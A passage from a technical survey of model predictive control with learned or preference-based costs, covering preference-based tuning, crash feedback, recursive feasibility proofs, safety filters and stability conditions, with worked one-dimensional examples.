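In the second task, a car travelling at 50 km/h had to overtake one that started 30 metres ahead and moved at 40 km/h. Five parameters had to be tuned: the time between control steps, the prediction horizon, the fraction of that horizon over which inputs could change, and the penalties on changes in speed and steering. GLISp found a controller that overtook smoothly, although Zhu and colleagues had failed to find any suitable numerical score for this task.

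These experiments demonstrate the method but don't measure its reliability. Each task had one tuning session, the judge was an author, and there was no independent way to tell how close the overtaking car's result came to the best possible one.

### What the judgement includes

A person who watches whole runs judges the closed loop. Someone who compared the one-step controllers with costs A and B from the previous section would see the blocks' motion grow under B and reject B, without knowing that the short horizon caused this. If the runs take place on the real machine, the person's judgement also reflects the effects of errors in the prediction model. In the overtaking task, the simulated car obeyed the same equations that the MPC approximated at each step, so the only model error whose effects the judge could see was that approximation.

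The judge also rejected controllers whose optimisation took longer than the time between control steps, a fault that comparing trajectories would not reveal. The chosen controller's optimisation took at most 0.0808 seconds of the 0.085-second interval, a margin of 5%. That maximum comes from 15 simulated seconds on one laptop, with one other car on the road. The comparisons provide no evidence about a slower computer, a second other car or a different speed difference.

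The number of tuned parameters must also stay small. The costs for the three blocks had 24 entries, whereas the studies in this section tune between two and five numbers. Designing the form of the cost by hand makes such a small number possible, but if no choice of weights gives the behaviour the person wants, more comparisons will not help.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

GLISp's surrogate gives a single value for each setting, with no measure of uncertainty. Preferential Bayesian optimisation instead uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The function's values at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution, with strong correlation between nearby settings. Each untested setting therefore has an expected value and a standard deviation.

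The unknown function is usually a utility g, with higher values for better runs. The model of the person's answers is close to Bradley–Terry, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((g(A) − g(B)) / (√2 s)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the size of the random error in each judgement. If A's utility is higher by s, the person prefers A with probability 0.76. There is no exact formula for the distribution of g after several answers, so practical methods approximate it with a normal distribution or draw samples from it.

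A common rule for choosing the next pair is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. It picks the A and B for which the expected value of the larger of g(A) and g(B) is highest. Suppose one setting is known to have utility 1. Pairing it with a candidate of mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1 gives an expected maximum of 1.01, while pairing it with one of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 gives 1.20. EUBO selects the second pair because the second candidate, although probably worse, has more chance of being much better. The rule doesn't account for how bad the losing run is. That's sensible for finding good settings quickly, but a bad run matters if someone is in the car.

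### Learning a passenger's driving style

*Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) presents an MPC that plans a car's path along a road. The cost is travel time plus weighted penalties on forward acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, and lengthwise and sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Road edges, a maximum speed and a joint limit on braking and cornering remain constraints, so the five weights can make a plan uncomfortable but cannot make it exceed these limits.

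They had found that tuning more than three weights took an impractical number of runs. To reduce that number, they used recordings of 22 laps that skilled drivers had driven on a 2.4-kilometre track in five different styles. They built a statistical model of human driving from four of the styles. They then simulated 3,125 combinations of weights and used a formula to score each simulated lap by how well it fitted this model. Before asking the passenger the first question, they added the 243 pairs with the largest differences in score to the data as artificial answers. They set the Gaussian process to allow for much larger errors in these answers than in the passenger's, so that the passenger could overrule them.

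In the test, another formula of the same kind, built from the fifth driving style, judged the laps in place of a human passenger. Theiner and colleagues ran each method five times, usually comparing two simulated laps in each of 50 rounds. In the run they describe in detail, the standard method needed about 60 comparisons to reach the quality that the informed method had after one. Sixty comparisons would take a real passenger 120 laps, or 288 kilometres. GLISp did about as well as the standard method with the same number of laps. The informed method also mostly avoided excessive speeds and the discomfort of braking or accelerating strongly while cornering hard.

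This comparison probably favours the informed method. The simulated passenger wanted the car to drive like a skilled person on the same track, and the prior data described how other skilled people drove there. A real passenger may want the car to drive differently from any human driver, and would also give less consistent answers.

*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (Theiner, Pfefferkorn et al., 2026) uses the numerical scores directly instead of turning them into artificial comparisons. The more successful of its two models is the sum of two Gaussian processes. The first learns the approximate score from 100 simulated laps, and the second learns from the comparisons how the passenger's preference differs from that score. The other model, which treats the scores and comparisons as equals and has to infer from the data how closely they agree, gave less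 consistent results.

A formula again stood in for the passenger. Preferential Bayesian optimisation without the scores needed about 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 laps, to match what either new model achieved before the first comparison. This saving is much smaller than the earlier study's 60 comparisons, but the two figures come from different baselines. The later study fitted the Gaussian process by sampling and rated the setting the model recommended, whereas the earlier one used a cruder approximation and rated the best lap tried so far. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) similarly adds sensor measurements to GLISp, and reports faster convergence and less user effort when tuning a vehicle's suspension.

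### When a trial fails

All these methods run each controller before anyone knows how it will behave. For the original GLISp, Zhu and colleagues advise stopping an unstable run and comparing it anyway. If both runs are unstable, the person can prefer the one that lasted longer. A failed run then counts as an ordinary lost comparison, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a slightly worse run from one that ended in a collision.

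Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021), in *C-GLISp*, also ask whether each run was feasible and whether it was satisfactory. In the overtaking task, a run was infeasible if there was a collision, the path was unstable or the optimisation was too slow. The algorithm estimates the probability that a new setting is feasible as a weighted average of the earlier labels, with the most weight on nearby settings. It estimates the probability that the setting is satisfactory in the same way, and the search penalises settings for which either estimate is low.

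C-GLISp can still choose a penalized setting if its surrogate value is promising enough to outweigh the penalty. It also reduces the penalty when the labels of tested settings are hard to predict from one another, to avoid ruling out good regions by mistake. The protection is therefore weaker when the algorithm is worse at predicting where failures occur.

They compared the methods on three artificial problems, each with an exact formula as the judge and 100 repetitions.

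| Problem | Feasible final answers: C-GLISp / GLISp / preferential Bayesian optimisation | Best possible value | Median value: C-GLISp / GLISp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird function | 100 / 100 / 91 | −48.4 | −47.95 / −48.33 |
| Camel function, hard constraints | 96 / 66 / 33 | −0.584 | −0.358 / −0.522 |
| Camel function, hard and soft constraints | 96 / 82 / 74 | −0.905 | −0.853 / −0.886 |

Lower values are better, and the medians include only feasible answers. The labels helped most where the feasible region was hard to find, but GLISp came closer to the optimum when it found that region. The counts cover only the final answers, not failures during the search.

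In the overtaking task, the first author again judged 50 simulated runs with 49 comparisons, and C-GLISp found a feasible and satisfactory controller. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many simulated cars crashed during the search. They also note that C-GLISp may miss the best setting. *GLISp-r* (2022), a variant, has convergence guarantees, but its search can still include dangerous trials.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, a method that needs no second model. The person can report a crash, which is either a physical failure or behaviour they strongly dislike. The algorithm then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed run loses to every successful run. After 16 successes and 4 crashes, the data contain 64 such comparisons, which lower the estimated utility around the settings used in the crashed runs.

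The tests used artificial functions in which about half of the possible settings crashed. The reduction depended on how the algorithm formed its pairs.

| Pair for each comparison | Crashes per run without crash reports | Crashes per run with crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| One new setting and the best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| One new setting and the previous one | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Two new settings | 0.18 | 0.12 |

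The 63% reduction that Menn and colleagues emphasise is from the first row. The reduction was one third with two new settings, as in the driving-style studies.

They also had people judge physical machines. Three members of the laboratory each tuned two timing parameters of a small quadcopter's backflip over 15 trials, and they arrived at different flips. Each had two or three crashes, and trials with a crash took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 for those without. The user who tuned four parameters of a balancing robot reported four crashes in 20 runs on a figure-eight course and three in 20 on a ramp, where the user complained of slow turning. None of the parameters tuned on these machines was a weight in an MPC cost.

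The third machine was a motor-driven pendulum that had to swing itself upright. In 20 runs per method, it failed 4 times with CrashPBO, 8 times without crash reports and 9 times with random settings. With a 5-gram weight attached, the counts were 6, 8 and 12. The results favor CrashPBO, but if it made no difference, a gap as large as 4 against 8 would still occur about three times in ten. One of the initial settings failed in the CrashPBO session but succeeded in the session without crash reports, so a single successful run does not show that a setting is reliable.

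Menn and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety. It learns from crashes, so some must occur, and the machine must be recoverable afterwards. Safe Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, is designed to avoid violations in every trial, with high probability. It starts from a setting known to be safe and moves only to settings that its model predicts are safe. This requires a measured quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, and correct assumptions about how quickly that quantity can change with θ.

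In artificial tests, the safe method SafeOpt had few crashes when its assumptions were correct, but it found settings no better than those from random search. With less accurate assumptions, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. An engineer can also screen out some candidates before any run, for instance with a stability check on the proposed weights.

Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, do prove that the system remains stable while it learns, though with a different type of controller. At every step, the controller adds a small random change to the input, the person says whether the present moment is better than the previous one, and the controller adjusts the input accordingly. They show that the state stays bounded on average and that the input comes close to the best constant value. The proof assumes a strongly convex cost, a machine that settles by itself under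 any constant input, and no limits on states or inputs. In their simulations, a lower-level controller had already stabilised the machine. The unstable one-dimensional system would also need such a controller before the person could be asked for the first comparison.

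## Heating control with an unknown cost: constraints that hold for any cost

Building occupants differ in how warm they like a room and how much they would pay for it. An air-conditioning controller therefore has to start before it has a good estimate of the cost, and learn from the occupants' reports while it runs. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2021), in *Regret Analysis of Learning-Based MPC with Partially-Unknown Cost Function*, prove that such a controller can keep the temperature within its limits from the first step, however wrong its cost estimate is. The guarantee holds because the standard proof of recursive feasibility uses the dynamics and the limits but not the cost.

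### The proof, with the cost left out

Suppose that the model is exact and the terminal set X_f is control-invariant. At time t the solver returns inputs u₀ to u_{N−1} with predicted states x₀ to x_N. All of them respect the limits, and x_N lies in X_f. The controller applies u₀. The rest takes four steps:

1. Because the model is exact, the next measured state is x₁, which is within the limits.
2. From x₁, the inputs u₁ to u_{N−1} lead to x_N exactly as planned, through states within the limits.
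3. Because X_f is control-invariant, some allowed input v takes x_N to another state in X_f.
4. The inputs u₁ to u_{N−1}, followed by v, are therefore a permitted plan at time t+1.

The solver will usually find a different plan with a better score. That plan also stays within the limits and ends in X_f, so the argument applies again at every later step.

Neither the stage cost nor the terminal cost appears in any of these steps, so the cost affects which permitted plan the controller chooses but not whether one exists. This is true whether the cost is a quadratic function, a neural network or a random number generator, and even if it changes completely between t and t+1.

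In the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), the terminal set can be the whole interval [−1, 1]. Suppose the state is 0.9, the horizon is two steps and the cost penalises inputs heavily. The controller might plan the inputs −0.9 and −0.8, which keep the state at 0.9 and then move it to 1. After the first input, the shifted plan is −0.8 and then −1, which moves the state to 1 and holds it there. This control is poor, but it stays within all the limits.

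### An invariant set on the first predicted step

Step 1 fails as soon as the model is slightly wrong. The real state then lies near x₁ rather than at it, and the shifted plan may miss the terminal set. Dogan and colleagues write the true dynamics as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where A and B are known matrices and w is everything the linear model leaves out. They don't know w, but they assume that it always lies in a known bounded set W.

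Their proof needs a set Ω of states within the limits and a fixed rule u = Kx. From every state in Ω, the rule must give an allowed input, and following it must keep the next state in Ω for every w in W. Such a set is called robustly invariant. Several published algorithms can compute one for linear models.

The controller then has to choose its first input so that Ax + Bu lies in Ω with enough room to spare for any w. The usual notation for this smaller set is Ω ⊖ W. MPC normally imposes an invariant set on the last predicted state, whereas this version imposes it on the first. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that this is enough:

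- The real next state is Ax + Bu + w. Since Ax + Bu lies in Ω ⊖ W, the real state lies in Ω and so respects the limits.
- From any state in Ω, the input Kx is allowed, and no w can push the resulting state out of Ω. So (A + BK)x lies in Ω ⊖ W, which makes Kx a permitted first input at the next step.
- Following the same rule for the rest of the horizon completes a permitted plan.

The controller never has to use Kx, whose role is to prove that the list of permitted inputs is not empty.

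The unknown parameters θ affect both the cost and the nonlinear part of the dynamics. The controller predicts the cost with a model that contains its current estimate of θ, but checks the limits with the fixed linear model. Theorem 1 therefore places no condition on how one estimate relates to the next. Dogan and colleagues remark that this separates safety from the design of the learning process. If new data reverse the estimate, the controller will behave differently, but the limits will still hold.

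With a disturbance of at most 0.1, the one-dimensional system becomes x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t). From the state a, the strongest input towards zero gives at worst 2a − 1 + 0.1. This is no larger than a only if a ≤ 0.9, so the largest usable set shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.9, 0.9]. The rule u = −(10/9)x has both required properties there. From 0.91, just outside the set, the worst disturbances push the state to 0.92, 0.94, 0.98 and then 1.06, even at full input. If the disturbance can exceed 0.5, no usable set exists.

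The cost can choose freely among the following inputs.

| Present state | Permitted inputs, no disturbance | Permitted inputs, disturbance up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 0 | −1 to −0.2 |
| 0.8 | −1 to −0.6 | −1 to −0.8 |
| 0.9 | −1 to −0.8 | −1 only |
| 1 | −1 only | none |

Near the target, the learned cost almost entirely determines the control input, but it has no effect at the edge of the allowed states. If the learned cost wrongly rewarded large states, the controller would drive the state to the edge and hold it there, within the limits but as far from the target as they allow.

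### The heating simulation

Dogan and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated room that it could cool but not heat. With x for the room temperature, v for the outside temperature, q for the heat that the occupants add and u for the share of time the air conditioner runs, the temperature 15 minutes later is

0.64x − 2.64u + 0.10v + q.

The temperature must stay between 20 and 24 °C and u between 0 and 0.5. The cost of a step is γ₁pu + (x − γ₂ − v)², where p is the price of electricity, which is higher between noon and 6 p.m. The controller is not given q, γ₁ (which weighs energy against comfort) or γ₂ (which sets the preferred temperature relative to the weather). After every step it receives the cost of that step with random noise added, so it learns from numerical scores rather than comparisons, but this difference does not affect Theorem 1.

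At step t, with probability c/t for a constant c, the controller gathers information by choosing a random input from those that keep the next state in Ω ⊖ W, so the random inputs also respect the limits. At all other steps, it fits the parameters to the scores so far and solves the MPC problem with them.

The researchers measured performance by regret, the extra cost compared with an MPC that has the same horizon and knows the true parameters. They averaged the results of 1,000 simulations, each with 100,000 steps covering almost three years. With a horizon of 10 steps, the regret was consistent with their theoretical bound, which grows like √T(log T)³ over T steps and therefore implies that the average regret per step tends to zero. A horizon of 10 gave lower costs than a horizon of 1.

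The paper does not report how often the temperature left its limits, so the evidence on this is the theorem, and whether the theorem applies depends on the weather. The paper gives 6.98 as the average of v and 17 as the average of q, but these two numbers are probably swapped. With the printed values, the room would settle above 45 °C even with the air conditioner at its maximum. If they are swapped, it would settle between 20.4 and 24.1 °C, depending on u.

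With the averages restored, the heat arriving in each step, 0.10v + q, averages 8.68. As long as it stays between 7.2 and 9.96, the rule u = (x − 20)/8 keeps a room that starts between 20 and 24 °C within those limits, so that temperature range is robustly invariant. If q stays at its average, this covers outside temperatures from about 2 to 30 °C. In a long spell at 35 °C, the room would settle at 25.4 °C even with the air conditioner at its limit, whatever the cost or learning method.

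### What the regret bound assumes

The regret bound requires much more than Theorem 1. The true cost must have the assumed form, with only its parameters unknown. An occupant who also dislikes rapid temperature changes would not fit the formula above, so the bound would not apply to that person. The noise in the scores must be independent from step to step and rarely extreme. Different parameters must produce scores different enough that the true parameters can be estimated from the data. The dynamics and the expected score must change smoothly with the state and input.

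The proof also assumes that the MPC with the true parameters is stable and that the distance to its resting point shrinks at every step to at most two thirds of its previous value. Without such an assumption, a learner could have low regret and still control the system badly. In the one-dimensional system with r = 3 and a horizon of one step, the controller that knows the exact cost still drives the state to its limit, and a learner that copied it would do the same with zero regret.

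The theorem also sets a minimum duration, because it requires c to lie between 4 and a third of the fourth root of T. This is possible only if T is at least 20,736 steps, or 216 days with 15-minute steps. The guarantee on the limits holds from the first step.

### When the limits can still fail

Theorem 1 depends entirely on the bound on w. Suppose the state in the one-dimensional system actually grows by a factor of 2.1 at each step instead of 2. The error is 0.1x, which is never more than 0.1, so the set [−0.9, 0.9] still guarantees that the limits hold. If the factor is 2.3, even the strongest input takes the state from 0.9 to 1.07.

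The cost has an indirect influence here because it determines which states the system visits. An engineer may have measured the model's errors while an older, gentler controller was running, and a learned cost that favours faster motion can take the machine into a region where nobody has checked the bound. The change in behaviour can be large, as with the three-block controllers trained on settling time, which used much larger forces.

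The theorem also assumes that the first optimization problem has a solution from the starting state. The paper's algorithm accepts any start within the limits, but with the disturbance, the problem has no solution from a start at 0.95.

Finally, the solver must return a permitted plan in time. The plan doesn't have to be the best one, which matters for costs such as neural networks, where solvers often stop at a local optimum. But a complicated cost can make the solver too slow to return a plan before the next input is due. An engineer can store the shifted plan, or the rule u = Kx, and apply it whenever the solver fails.

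### Soft limits depend on the scale of the cost

All of this holds for hard limits, which exclude a plan whatever its objective value. A soft limit is only a penalty in the objective, so whether it holds depends on the size of the rest of the objective.

This example uses the one-dimensional system without disturbance, a horizon of one step, and the cost x₁² + 3u², where x₁ is the next state. At x = 0.9, minimizing this cost alone gives u = −0.45 and a next state of 1.35. Adding a penalty of 10 times the amount by which x₁ exceeds 1 changes the best input to −0.8 and the next state to exactly 1. Any penalty weight above 2.8 gives the same result in this state, so the soft limit has the same effect here as a hard one.

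Multiplying the learned cost by 10 changes no ranking, but the penalty weight would then have to exceed 28. With the old weight of 10, the controller applies −0.575, and the next state is 1.225. No permitted input can bring the state back from there or from any other state above 1.

A Bradley–Terry fit sets the scale of the cost by how often a person errs, so a consistent person produces a larger cost than one who wavers, even if both have the same preferences. A penalty that enforces a safety limit for the second person could therefore be too small for the first. An engineer can reduce this risk by fixing the scale of the cost after every fit, but still has to find a penalty large enough in every state the system might reach.

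Softening is still useful once a disturbance has broken a hard limit, because the optimisation with that limit then has no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, put the softened limits in a separate optimisation that always has a solution and is designed to bring the system back to states from which the hard limits can hold. This avoids trading violations off against comfort or speed in a single sum. Recovery is possible only where the inputs are strong enough, so even this method cannot bring the one-dimensional system back from 1.225.

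### Safety filters

The same protection works for controllers that do no planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, place a predictive safety filter between a learning algorithm and the machine. The algorithm proposes an input, and the filter searches for a plan that stays within the limits, ends in a terminal set where a known safe controller can take over, and starts with an input as close as possible to the proposed one. The filter then applies the first input of that plan, which is the proposed input itself whenever such a plan can start with it.

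This is an MPC whose cost is the distance between its first input and the proposal. The proof of recursive feasibility holds for any cost, so it holds here whatever the algorithm proposes.

Suppose an algorithm proposes u = 0.5 at every step of the undisturbed one-dimensional system. At x = 0.2, the filter allows this input, and the state moves to 0.9. The permitted input nearest to 0.5 is then −0.8, which moves the state to 1, after which the filter applies −1 at every step. The filter keeps the state within the interval but does not bring it to the target. Wabersich and Zeilinger likewise note that their filter keeps a system safe without necessarily controlling it well, and they suggest that it could also overrule a student driver.

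Their full method uses a model learned from data and aims to satisfy all limits at all times with a chosen probability. It tightens the limits along the plan to allow for growing uncertainty, and enters poorly modelled regions cautiously. If no new plan exists at some step, the filter uses the rest of the last successful plan, planning over a shorter horizon, and then switches to the safe controller in the terminal set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that such a filter doesn't need a large safe set in advance, because planning can bring the system to a small one from a distance.

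Filters could prevent crashes in the trial runs of the previous section, but they would also change the driving that the person judges. A controller that the filter has to correct at every corner may look acceptable, and it would then rank well in the preference data. Recording how often the filter intervened would help to distinguish it from a controller that drives well unaided.

A filter can also disturb a system that was running smoothly. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies a filter to antibody production and learns how large a safety margin to keep. The paper does not prove stability and assumes that the filter's corrections are small enough for the process to remain stable.

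Some recent filters are learned, usually because an exact safe set is too hard to compute. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports an experiment in which a person tried to race a real car round an oval track. The filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) and slowed the car before turns, and the car stayed within the track's edges throughout. This is encouraging evidence for that car and track, but it is not a proof like the one above, because a learned filter can misclassify a state as safe or unsafe. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold at which such a filter takes over, based on its past errors. This led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold in two simulated environments, and they describe their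 guarantee as soft rather than hard.

### Limits learned from corrections

So far, an engineer has written down the limits, but this is sometimes as difficult as writing the cost. A robot that pours water must not spill any, but few people could express that as a formula for the position and tilt of its hand.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, reverse the usual arrangement: the cost is fixed and the robot learns the constraint. A plan ξ counts as safe if

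g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θ_rφ_r(ξ) ≤ 0.

The designer chooses the features φ, and the r weights θ are unknown. A person watches the robot and corrects it by giving a direction, such as left or up, without having to say how far.

Each correction rules out some values of θ. The method assumes that people weigh the task's cost J against the distance from danger, in the form J − γ log(−g), where γ is a small fixed number. The second term grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit. If a person pushes the robot to the left, then moving left should, on average, lower this quantity. The algorithm discards the values of θ for which it would not. It also discards those under which the robot's current plan would already be unsafe, on the assumption that people intervene before that happens. Because g is linear in θ, the boundary of each cut is a line when θ has two weights and a plane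 when it has three.

The robot always uses weights from the centre of the region that remains. More precisely, it takes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. The cut passes through this point, so each correction removes at least a fraction 1/r of the region's volume. If the acceptable weights fill a ball of radius ρ, the number of corrections needed is at most

log(τρ^r / V) / log(1 − 1/r), rounded up,

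where V is the volume of the initial region and τ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions.

In the paper's test with a simulated pendulum, r = 2, V = 64 and ρ = 0.02, so the formula allows 16 corrections. (The paper gives 17.28, apparently because its calculation leaves out τ = π.) Over 50 runs with simulated corrections, the method needed 11.8 on average. For a robot arm with five unknown weights, it needed 25 to 30, well below the 69 the formula allows.

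Fifteen people then tried the method. In two computer games, they taught a drone to fly through a gate and an arm to reach through a slot, and 89.3% of the attempts succeeded, with about 16 corrections per success. For a real arm pouring water, the success rate was 84.0%, with 6.9 corrections per success. Most failures in the studies came from wrong corrections. A cut is permanent, so a mistaken "up" can remove the correct weights.

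The algorithm checks for one kind of error, an initial region that doesn't contain the correct weights. In that case, the estimate moves towards the region's boundary, and the algorithm reports that it has probably failed. In the pendulum test with such a region, it stopped after seven corrections.

The guarantee therefore depends on the features, the initial region and the assumed way people correct. It also covers only what people had reason to correct. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge, and the learned limit matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a new target is below the gate.

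Learning a limit while the robot moves also breaks the argument of Theorem 1, which allows the cost to change between steps but not the constraints. Suppose the one-dimensional system is at 0.8 when a correction narrows the state limit from 1 to 0.5. The strongest permitted input brings the state only to 0.6, which is still outside the limit, so the new problem has no solution. The pendulum test constrained the next predicted state, as the heating controller does, but without an invariant set inside the constraint. During learning, a person with an emergency stop protected against such cases.

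### Weights that cannot change the rules

A second approach keeps the rules fixed and uses people's preferences only to rank the behaviours that obey those rules. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) write traffic rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car always stays below the speed limit" or "the car eventually stops before the sign".

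Each rule gives a behaviour a number called its robustness, which is positive if the behaviour satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For a speed limit, the robustness at one moment is the limit minus the speed. The robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest value over time, and that of an "eventually" rule is the largest. For two rules joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller of their two values, and for "or" it is the larger.

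The learned part is a set of positive weights that multiply these values before the comparison. A positive weight doesn't change a value's sign, and the sign of the smallest or largest of several values depends only on their signs. The weighted robustness of a complete rule therefore has the same sign as its unweighted robustness.

In the one-dimensional example, the rule requires the state and the input to both stay in [−1, 1], and the score is the smaller of the two weighted margins. All three runs start at 0.5, and the starting state doesn't count toward the score.

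| Run | Inputs | States that follow | State margin | Input margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ease | −0.75, −0.5 | 0.25, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Drift | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The weights determine whether Hold or Ease ranks first, but no positive weights can bring Drift above zero. If someone preferred Drift, the method would fail to reproduce that answer.

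A run that only just satisfies a rule scores zero whatever the weights, so the method cannot rank it against similar runs. This always happens with a rule that requires a speed of exactly zero, as at a stop sign. Karagulle and colleagues therefore replaced that part of the rule with a yes-or-no signal.

In the study, eight people compared simulated drives past a stop sign and eight compared drives towards a pedestrian crossing, with 50 pairs in each scenario. All the drives obeyed the rules. For each fit, the researchers tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. On new pairs, the chosen weights predicted 77.0% of the answers for the stop sign and 91.4% for the crossing. A Bradley–Terry model predicted 75.7% and 88.4%, so the fixed rules did not make the predictions worse.

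They then tested one participant's models on pairs in which one drive broke the stop-sign rule. The table shows how often each model ranked the lawful drive higher.

| Model | Trained on lawful drives only | Trained with 50 lawful–unlawful pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted temporal logic | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |

The 100% in the first row follows from the arithmetic and would be the same for any participant. The Bradley–Terry model did worse than chance when trained without examples of violations, even though unweighted robustness was one of its inputs. Adding such examples helped a lot, but the model still selected the unlawful drive in 13% of the new pairs. The support vector machine, another standard classifier, made no mistakes on the 50 test pairs after this training, though it could still make mistakes on others.

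Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, replace the random search with an exact one. This is difficult because the weights multiply one another. Logarithms turn these products into sums but exist only for positive numbers, so the method first removes the parts of each rule whose sign shows that they cannot affect the score. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem for which solvers can find a provably best answer. In a test with a simulated robot that had to visit certain areas and avoid another, reversing one of five preferences changed its route.

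They also applied the method to Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula combined grid position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car in front and laps completed. They learned its weights from the final rankings of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and tested it on the 2025 race. Without the cars that failed to start or finish, the learned formula ordered 92.9% of the training pairs correctly, compared with 86.7% for random search. On the 2025 race, however, it scored 81.7%, while random search averaged 82.5%. In this case, the solver reached its four-hour limit before it could prove that its answer was the best. With those cars included, the learned formula scored 85.3% on the new race and random search 78.8%. But when the researchers left lap times out of the formula, it scored 90.2% in training and 64.7% on the new race.

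In this method, "safe" means satisfying whatever rule the expert wrote. For the races, the conditions in the formula included a lap time of at most 150 seconds and pit stops of at most 30 seconds, and the guarantee was that no weights could rank a run that violated them above one that satisfied them. Karagulle and colleagues name the dependence on expert knowledge as the main limitation.

The guarantee also applies to the ranking of runs rather than to the operation of a machine. A controller that maximises the weighted score will choose a lawful plan whenever one with a positive score exists. To ensure that such a plan still exists at the next step, the controller needs an invariant set, as the heating controller does.

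## A neural-network cost and the conditions for stability

The heating controller keeps a room between 20 and 24 °C whatever it has learned about the occupants, but it could hold the room at 24 °C when everyone wants 21. Stability means reaching the target and staying there, and it depends on the cost. *On generalized terminal state constraints for model predictive control* (2012) reports that, with a general stage cost, the controller still has a permitted plan at every step and respects its limits, but convergence and stability "depend on the properties of the stage cost". The standard proof shows which properties these are.

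### Why the optimal cost falls at every step

Rawlings and colleagues prove stability by showing that V(x), the cost of the best plan from state x, is a Lyapunov function. They compare this function to the energy in a mechanical system, which friction reduces until the system comes to rest.

With an infinite horizon, V would fall automatically. After the first step of the best plan, the rest of that plan is still the best way to continue, so V falls by exactly the stage cost of that step. With a finite horizon, each new plan includes one step that the previous plan did not, and this extra step can cost more than the controller has just paid. The proof therefore makes two demands on the cost:

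1. The stage cost must grow away from the target. For every allowed input, ℓ(x, u) ≥ α(|x|), where α is zero at zero and increases without bound.
2. From every state x in the terminal set, some allowed input v must keep the next state in that set and satisfy V_f(f(x, v)) ≤ V_f(x) − ℓ(x, v).

The second condition is that, under some local controller, the terminal cost V_f falls at each step by at least the stage cost. Applying this condition repeatedly shows that V_f(x) is at least the total stage cost of running that controller from x onward, so the terminal cost must not underestimate the cost incurred after the horizon.

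The proof uses the same shifted plan as the proof of recursive feasibility. Suppose the best plan from x has the inputs u₀ to u_{N−1} and the states x₀ to x_N. At the next step, the controller could apply u₁ to u_{N−1} and then v. This shifted plan costs

V(x) − ℓ(x₀, u₀) − V_f(x_N) + ℓ(x_N, v) + V_f(f(x_N, v)).

By the second demand, the last three terms add up to zero or less. The best plan from x₁ costs no more than the shifted one, so

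V(x₁) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x₀, u₀).

The first requirement ensures that V falls at every step until the state is at the target. V is also at least as large as the first stage cost, so a small V means the state is close to the target. The full proof also needs an upper bound on V near the target, which usually follows from the terminal cost. Summing the inequality over all steps gives the performance guarantee that the closed loop's total stage cost is at most V(x(0)).

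A learned cost can easily fail the first demand by omitting part of the state. Krupa and colleagues, for instance, allow a σ that depends only on inputs and measured outputs. This does not necessarily rule out stability. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, note that a quadratic cost may omit some directions of the state if the system is detectable. Roughly, this means that anything the cost omits either dies out or eventually affects something it includes.

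In the extreme case, the stage cost ignores the state. *Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that the closed loop still converges to the best steady cost. But states that start close to a resting point may first move away from it, so this convergence is not asymptotic stability. The paper has to modify the stage cost to obtain asymptotic stability.

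### A network that scores the whole run

In the method of Krupa and colleagues, the learned cost σ can be almost any function of a trajectory, including a neural network that maps all the predicted states and inputs to one number. With such a network, the descent proof fails at its first formula. That formula subtracts ℓ(x₀, u₀) from V(x), which works because the old plan and the shifted plan share N − 1 steps and each shared step has the same cost in both. The network assigns a cost only to the whole trajectory, so ℓ(x₀, u₀) is not defined.

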